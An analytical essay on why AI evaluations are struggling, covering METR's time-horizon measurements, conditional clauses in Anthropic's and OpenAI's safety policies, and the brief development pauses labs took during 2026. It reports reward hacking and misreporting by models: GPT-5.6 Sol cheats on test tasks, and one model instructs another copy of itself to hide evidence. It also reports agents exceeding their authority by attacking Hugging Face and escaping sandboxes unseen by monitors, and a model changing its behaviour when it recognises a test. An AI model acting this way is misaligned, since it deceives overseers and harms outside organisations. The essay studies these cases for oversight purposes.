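where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30, which implies a b of roughly 0.82. The curve then gives the model an 88% chance on a 15-minute task and a 29% chance on an eight-hour one.

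To locate h, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, but long tasks are scarce. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* questions both the measured and the estimated times that people need to complete the tasks. Testers could drop tasks on which they were stuck and mostly had to stop after eight hours, so averaging only the successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Nobody completed the contributor's own task under timed conditions, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours that one playtester reported. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of the tasks are public, so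 a developer could train a model on similar work and inflate its time horizon, perhaps without meaning to.

These weaknesses mattered less while models were failing many tasks. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Timothy Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 (*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). The drop to 12 probably comes from a modelling mistake that METR (2026) corrected in March. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less.

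METR had tried to find the upper limit of what its task suite could measure the previous November. It calculated the time horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The result was about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes once METR removed seven faulty tasks. METR still thought then that its suite could measure more capable agents. By the time of METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

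Models also nearly outgrew another suite within months. It measures how well they solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its makers predicted that models' time horizons on such problems could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and might reach 30 by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, which is close to the limit of what the suite can measure.

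### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270

METR's test suite no longer produced a usable result with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR tested with its standard software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the time horizon is more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If METR discards the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

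An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different estimates. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four without cheating, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the evaluators discard the cheating attempts, and 80% if cheating counts as success. With the b of 0.82 from above, these rates put the horizon at about 10, 37 and 86 hours. The real spread was wider partly because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

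Counting cheating as success multiplies GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon by at least 24. Seven months earlier, the same choice raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by only about 40%, from 2 hours and 42 minutes to 3 hours and 50 minutes.

Counting cheating as failure could understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success could greatly overstate that ability, because a loophole in a test may have no equivalent in real work. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because the model was outside the range of METR's own test, this conclusion relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, which made METR more dependent on the company whose model it was judging.

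Another month with GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved this only if METR had used the time to build longer tasks that are harder to cheat on. Evaluators can build such tests before a model exists. In that respect the ceiling is a contingent limit, but it came more from a shortage of preparation than from the release date.

### How fast a longer suite would age

METR would have to extend its reliable range tenfold, from 16 hours to 160, to measure models properly on tasks that take four working weeks. A tenfold increase in models' time horizons takes log<sub>2</sub>(10) = 3.3 doublings. If horizons double every four months, a pace METR had already considered in 2025, models would reach 160 hours in about 13 months. At half that pace, they would take about 27 months. METR's January figures for models released since 2024 imply a doubling every 89 days, at which rate models would take less than 10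 months.

METR also took about ten months to get from the first version of its suite, in March 2025, to the enlarged one. If METR began building a 160-hour suite when models reached 16 hours and again needed ten months, the new suite would be useful for about three months at the four-month pace and about 17 months at the slower one. At the 89-day pace, models would reach the suite's ceiling before it was ready. The comparison is rough, because METR was doing other work in those ten months and could build faster with more people. But that upgrade only doubled the number of long tasks and left fewer of them with human timings than before.

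Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, since METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Timing three people on each of thirty such tasks would cost at least $720,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Recruiting people may be harder, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take a test.

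One way around this is to estimate how long a task would take a human. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR developed with Epoch AI, asks models to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the original code. Rein (2026) announced its first results in April, and the full version followed in June. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. It estimates that the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That range spans about three doublings, or a year of AI progress at the four-month pace. Contamination is also a problem, because models may have seen the original programs during training.

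MirrorCode can still measure improvement. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks. But one attempt at one of its largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. Evaluators can run many attempts in parallel, but they cannot fit a 19-day attempt into a one-week window. As models take on longer work, tests of that work take longer to run, even when the tasks have already been built. Lack of time then becomes a problem even for automated tests, which were supposed to be quick.

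Competition affects testing indirectly. It encourages developers to raise capabilities quickly, which makes each test suite obsolete sooner, and it gives each developer little reason to pay for tests that all of them would use. Delaying a release by a few weeks would not change either incentive. A longer delay would help evaluators catch up if training also slowed.

### When a model knows it is a test

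Longer tasks would not stop models from behaving differently when tested. METR's *Progress Report* states that AI systems are typically aware when someone is testing them, and that they can and do choose to behave better. This mainly undermines tests of propensity, but a model might also deliberately do worse on a test of ability. METR is working on automated monitors to catch both cheating and deliberate failure.

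METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents during internal use, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour and OpenAI had reported it to METR. METR worries about a later model that shows less misbehaviour. That model might be safer, or its training might have made it better at avoiding detection, and METR considers it impossible to tell which from ordinary pre-release tests. Telling them apart would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

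METR is exploring test environments that could pass for real use, though it does not know whether they are feasible. It is also looking at ways to tell from a model's reasoning or internal activity whether the model suspects it is being tested. For this problem, evaluators are short of methods and access more than they are short of time. Competition explains the gap only to the extent that it leads developers to withhold access or neglect the research.

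### Learning by releasing

Some developers argue that many faults only show up when people use the system. OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". It releases a model, learns from how people use and abuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. On this view, a long test before release delays the most informative test, which is public use.

The argument is sound for faults that are rare but not disastrous. Suppose a fault appears once in 10 million conversations. A team that tests 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a product with 100 million conversations a day will show it about ten times on the first day. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the Centre for Future Generations, gives real cases. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users after its release, and people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a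 day although OpenAI had tested them. The essay concludes, contrary to OpenAI, that governments should set limits before anyone develops such systems.

Learning by release works only if the harm is visible, limited and reversible. A single misuse of a model to build a biological weapon would do great harm before the developer could learn from it, and a developer cannot recall a stolen model by correcting the next one. Some dangers also arise before release. In its essay on risks before deployment, METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before a model is widely used inside the company, and forecasting them before training.

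Developers can sometimes learn such lessons without a public release. GPT-4's answers became safer while a limited group of outsiders tested it. In July 2026, an internal OpenAI evaluation harmed an outside company when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by building a new test of whether a model facing an impossible task will exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The zero is OpenAI's own figure, from a test modelled on a failure it already knew about, and a model could also score zero by recognising the test.

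A release to a small number of selected users could provide some of the same information with less at stake. It adds time for testing only if the developer is willing to stop when something goes wrong. But a small release earns less and gives rivals time to catch up, so the competitive pressure that keeps a developer from testing for another month may also keep it from releasing slowly.

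## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Since 2023, several frontier developers have published policies on when they would hold a model back. A firm promise could protect safety checks from pressure to release, because the company would have made the decision before it knew how close its rivals were. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some of their promises conditional on what rivals do.

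### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that the system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

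Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose.

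The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such AI make a strong argument that nobody, including state-backed thieves and the developer's own chief executive, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment, and publish reports that outsiders review. Most of these new promises are to make an effort and report on it, whereas the old promise was to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public goals, "not hard commitments".

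Anthropic also gave a reason for the rewrite that could apply to a company without rivals. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This incentive mattered because deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold had become a matter of judgement. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

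People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by an insider who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The essay concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change. These views can both be right, because the old promise was unconditional while it stood, but Anthropic's leadership and board could change it without anyone else's consent.

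### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The table adds a fourth situation that these commitments don't cover.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
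| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
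| A competitor is level or close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No delay |

A race is most dangerous in the fourth situation. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its commitments don't cover, and it clarified in April that it remains free to do so. That leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time, when the pressure to release is strongest.

The two promises to delay also take effect late, because they apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI has dramatically accelerated progress, which Anthropic defines as roughly doubling its rate. For example, if effective computing power (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) normally grows ninefold in a year, it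 would have to grow about 81-fold in a year to meet the second test. A model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon but couldn't do this research would not trigger either promise, although Anthropic has separate plans for protecting such a model.

Anthropic's promise to use a lead is easier to end than to begin, because it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic does not specify in the clause how many months' lead counts as significant.

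### OpenAI's adjustment clause and its equivalents

OpenAI made some of its safeguards conditional ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI also needs sufficient safeguards while developing it.

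If a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" the rival's actions and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, with supporting evidence. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a shorter version, which said only that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements", but the full clause is considerably narrower.

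The reasoning behind OpenAI's clause is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards may prevent little additional harm. The reasoning is weaker for a model that escapes its developer's control, because a rival's escaped model does not make OpenAI's any less dangerous, and the two risks add up. Yet the clause covers OpenAI's dangerous-capability categories without distinguishing between misuse and loss of control.

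When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning how dangerous other companies' released models already are. OpenAI did not attach the adjustment clause's conditions to this ordinary judgement, so a rival's careless release could in principle influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

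OpenAI is rewriting the framework. It announced this in August 2026 and planned to involve outside organisations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* put Astra at that level on 1 September under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI was working on a framework for its newer practices. In November it was still using the Critical rating, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December, so the adjustment clause would still be in force.

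Google DeepMind included a broader condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In its Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" makes this promise depend on rivals, because Meta's model is arguably no longer unique once a competitor's model offers the same dangerous help.

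### What happens when two developers hold such clauses

Suppose safeguards had a single score out of 100 and two developers had adopted OpenAI's clause. One scores 80 and the other 60. The first may drop to 61, since that is still more protective than its rival. The second cannot use the clause, because its rival's safeguards are stronger. If both have accurate information, the decline stops there. Both could fall further only if a third developer released an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. If that model's safeguards scored 30, both developers could drop to 31, provided they judged that this would hardly affect the overall risk.

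Mistakes can turn this into a downward spiral. Suppose both developers start at 80 and each underestimates the other's safeguards by 10 points. The first thinks its rival is at 70 and drops to 71. The second thinks the first is at 61 and drops to 62. The first then thinks the second is at 52 and drops to 53. After these three moves, both have much weaker safeguards than before, though each has acted honestly and believes it is still the more careful one.

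OpenAI's conditions are a partial defence. Rigorous confirmation should catch a 10-point error in a safety score, and a public announcement gives the rival better information before it responds. But no such score exists. One company may have better filters against misuse and another better monitoring, so each can sincerely consider itself more protective. Some of the evidence is also confidential, and a developer may not be able to confirm anything about a rival that publishes little.

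The condition on overall risk can also fail if a developer compares each reduction in safeguards only with the risk just before it. Several reductions can then each pass even if their combined effect would not. Twenty changes that each raise the risk by 1% raise it by 22% in total. A developer could prevent this by always comparing the new risk with the original level, but OpenAI's clause does not specify a fixed starting point.

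Weaker safeguards can save a company a lot of money. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring that uses roughly 20% more computing power and made it mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, according to The Next Web. A competitor that skips such monitoring can use that computing power for training. Both companies therefore have a reason to interpret uncertain evidence as justifying weaker safeguards.

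Anthropic's clause about a significant lead can fail even when every rival behaves well, since a rival only has to catch up. Suppose that the leader is 6 months ahead, needs 10 months to verify its system, and no longer considers a lead significant once it falls to 3 months. If the follower keeps working at the same speed, the leader has to wait only 3 months before its promise lapses. The follower has no lead, so it never promised to wait. Both have kept their word, and 7 months of verification remain. More generally, the promised wait is

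L − m,

where L is the lead and m is the lead at which the promise lapses. Two developers that are level promise no wait at all.

The commitment to match careful competitors could support a better outcome if two developers hold it and both can show that they have contained the risk, because each must then keep up with the other. But if neither can show this, the commitment doesn't require either of them to start. Anthropic's obligation also depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so a single secretive company can release Anthropic from it. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would do so would be 41%.

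The two companies' clauses could also affect each other. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards after a careless release elsewhere, it would have to say so publicly. That announcement might convince Anthropic that at least one competitor could not contain the risk, and Anthropic's promise to match its competitors would then lapse. Anthropic would not have to lower its own safeguards, but it would have one less reason to wait.

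The clauses let companies lower their safeguards without breaking a promise, but the known cases of loosening happened differently. Anthropic rewrote its policy, anticipating careless rivals. OpenAI has been in a dispute over what its framework already required. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), safety experts argue that GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached the High level for cyber risk in February, should have had additional safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its framework required them only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said this model had not demonstrated. A company that interprets its own rules can lower its safeguards through a favourable reading, without changing the text.

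### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" is a powerful way to counteract it. In such a race, a developer shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals copy it because they want to attract the same staff and customers. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods that the developer publishes. Detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the whole industry.

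Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. He reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

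This mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But Amodei does not name the practices or the companies in this account, and he has an obvious stake in the conclusion. Interest in a practice is also not the same as adopting it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic. Other companies would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

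Safety policies are the clearest example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed within months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* credited other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches, which is unusually direct evidence that one company's example influenced another. But Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, the part of its policy that would have allowed the most time for verification.

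Outside evaluators are a more recent example. In September 2026 Anthropic committed on its own to embedded evaluators, and it has begun working with them. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. The other two, Goodfire and Transluce, will analyse models during training and look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests. They will get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including source code and training data.

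That access could remove one of the contingent limits on verification. It is harder to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced OpenAI's decision. OpenAI said that the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It signed the agreements after the Hugging Face breach and in the same week that California sued the company over safety. Competition for talent may have contributed, but politics and the threat of liability explain the decision at least as well.

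Weaker evidence comes from October, when OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public guidelines for its models' behaviour, around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted that this echoed the written "constitution" Anthropic uses to shape Claude. The resemblance does not show that OpenAI copied the constitution.

Safety practices probably spread most easily when they are visible and fairly inexpensive. Anthropic's commitment to copy a competitor's better safeguard, for example, applies only if the cost is similar or lower, and it does not necessarily require a delay. Waiting for months is expensive, and a rival that doesn't wait gains ground.

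Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic, by competing for the lead, induces other companies to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei acknowledges that the leading company can do more to raise others' standards but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to compete for first place.

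They disagree partly about how the time needed for verification and the time available for it change. Suppose that shared methods and better access shorten verification by 3 months. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier brings the next dangerous system forward by 1 month, the gap shrinks by 2 months. If it brings the system forward by 5 months, the gap grows by 2. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it makes sacrifices to do the right thing only some of the time. Neither estimates how much Anthropic has accelerated its rivals, and without that figure the recruitment stories are not enough to settle the question.

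## Developers that paused alone in 2026, and the dispute over stopping

In a unilateral pause, one developer halts training or release without agreement from its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this several times in the second half of 2026, mostly for days or weeks. Such pauses should be rare if competition is as harsh as the two companies assume in their policies. By November, people who fear a catastrophe from AI were arguing about whether careful companies should stop building more powerful models altogether.

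### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses after it

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own. Many of the agents went outside the test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test scored them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

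Anthropic had a similar problem. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that the company had admitted its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

| Developer and start | What stopped | How long | What the time was for | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks | Tighter security and more safety tests | OpenAI's own decision |
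| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | A few weeks, until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs | OpenAI's own decision |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Security and alignment work | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Finding and repairing ways out of its test systems | OpenAI finished the repairs and resumed on 1 October |
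| OpenAI, late September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Meeting its safety standards | OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Protecting the model from theft and improving alignment | Still in force in early December |
| Anthropic, November | General release of some new frontier models | No fixed term | Better filters against misuse | Still in force in early December |
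| Anthropic, 30 November | Use of each new frontier model in research on capabilities | 14 days per model | Safety and security work, which the rule allows | The 14 days run out |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic described its summer measures in a post on 31 August.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and some succeeded. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said that agents had moved between systems and reached the live internet. It patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It announced this on 23 October.

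Eleven days were enough because OpenAI was only looking for holes in its own systems and could test each repair. Even so, it claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that the two organisations had not verified this.

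GPT-6.1 Astra had a different problem. According to Reuters, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, although GPT-6 Astra had never exceeded its scope in the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack. The tests may have differed, but a good result for one version was evidently a poor guide to the next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model released in November mainly as a tool for demanding professional work. The system card rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). So shelving GPT-6.1 Astra delayed OpenAI's next frontier model by several weeks at most.

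### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay is unusual because no incident prompted it, according to Amodei. The company moved the start of its next pretraining run, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and might postpone it again. The Spanish-language site Diario TI reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. The site also reports that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal.

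Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. There is one piece of supporting evidence. On 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blog's author believes Anthropic did postpone something.

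The 14-day wait is even harder to check. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. The boundary can be unclear, since a tool that finds bugs in training software can make training both safer and faster. The rule limits only what Anthropic's researchers do with the model, so it adds no time for checks before release.

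### What waiting cost

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that no company wants to slow down first, because its rivals could use each week of delay to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers.

Rivals kept releasing models during the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's September pause began. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the pause ended, as 9to5Google reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, when Anthropic was due to begin pretraining. But these companies had been developing their models for months, so they would probably have released them at about the same time without the pauses. The paused companies also kept selling. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six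 days after it restarted its largest run, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in the month it had planned to begin pretraining.

There is little sign that customers left. At the end of September, Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. A mid-August report had put it at just over $40 billion. These figures are uncertain, and much of the increase may come from the release of Astra. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

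Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, when Amodei announced the new measures. The company had first sold them for $83 each, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters. The rise isn't good evidence that investors approved of the measures. As Tech Trenches points out, the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy. The prospectus had also disclosed the pretraining delay a month earlier, so investors could already have allowed for its cost. And most of the cost of a pretraining delay comes months after the planned start, when the finished model would have gone on sale.

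Anthropic had already made a longer delay before the Hugging Face incident, holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the clearest case of a company giving up part of its lead, though the estimate is Amodei's own.

Companies can pause despite competition, but they seem to do so only for less time than their lead, or briefly enough that they can soon catch up. All of the 2026 pauses with a known length fit this pattern, and none of them involved a company that expected to lose its place for good. Many of the pauses also protected the company itself from model theft or another incident like the one at Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of how long a company would wait when the danger falls mainly on other people.

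The pauses also did little for the harder part of verification. According to Rodriguez, testers found that Astra recognised about half of the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Competition may explain why OpenAI did not wait longer, but a few more weeks would probably not have shown whether the model was safe, because it could often recognise the tests.

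Pauses may also set companies back further in the future. Rodriguez argues that once a rival's AI can do all AI research work, a company that stops for a month could fall several months behind. There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up this research. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR found Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled within a year, largely because of its own AI, although Anthropic withheld much of the evidence for commercial reasons.

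Suppose a leading developer is 13 weeks ahead, measured at its rivals' past pace, and stops all work for six weeks. If its rivals keep to that pace, its lead falls to 7 weeks. If they work twice as fast, its lead falls to 1 week, and if they work three times as fast, it ends up 5 weeks behind. A company that expects research to speed up therefore has a reason to pause early, while a pause would use up less of its lead. If it waits until a model is clearly dangerous, a pause of the same length could erase its lead.

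### Alexander's case against stopping alone

The blogger Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in *Against SURA*, which argues against the view that careful AI companies must stop even if their rivals carry on. On this view, employees who fear a catastrophe should also quit, even if they work on safety, and a country that sees the danger should restrict AI without waiting for others.

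Alexander does want a pause. His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is for everyone, including governments, to stop together. But he doubts this will happen, so he also wants a good fallback, Plan C, in which the careful companies build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become extremely dangerous, they pause together and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it just before less careful companies catch up.

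Alexander objects that SURA sacrifices the fallback to improve the chances of the first choice. He argues that if careful companies stop now and their safety researchers leave, the companies in front at the critical moment will be those that care least about safety. In an exchange with Oliver Habryka, a critic of the fallback, Alexander gave a really good version of the fallback a better than 90% chance of working. He still put the overall risk of disaster at 25%, because he does not expect the real world to go that well.

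### A pause that ends if nobody follows

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks that Alexander chose a version of the unilateral pause that is easy to criticize. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a limited pause, in which one developer announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs and perhaps its smaller-scale capabilities research. The developer moves the staff to alignment and products rather than dismissing them, and it resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause.

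Pausing this way avoids most of Alexander's objection, because the company keeps its staff and can return to the race. A company that starts 12 weeks ahead and gives its rivals 4 weeks to respond still leads by about 8 weeks if they refuse. The company can also begin at once, since it defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, whereas an agreement between companies would need a definition that fits all of them.

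A company that promises to stop only if its rivals do loses nothing when they refuse, but Irving argues that companies are not necessarily more likely to make this promise than an unconditional one. To keep it, a company must judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals have done or would do, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. Anthropic made such a pledge in June 2026, offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed it as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep.

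The pauses of 2026 are a poor test of Irving's plan. They were mostly for repairs or security work, so rivals without such work had little reason to join. They do show that a large developer can survive a short pause in training and then resume, which the plan requires.

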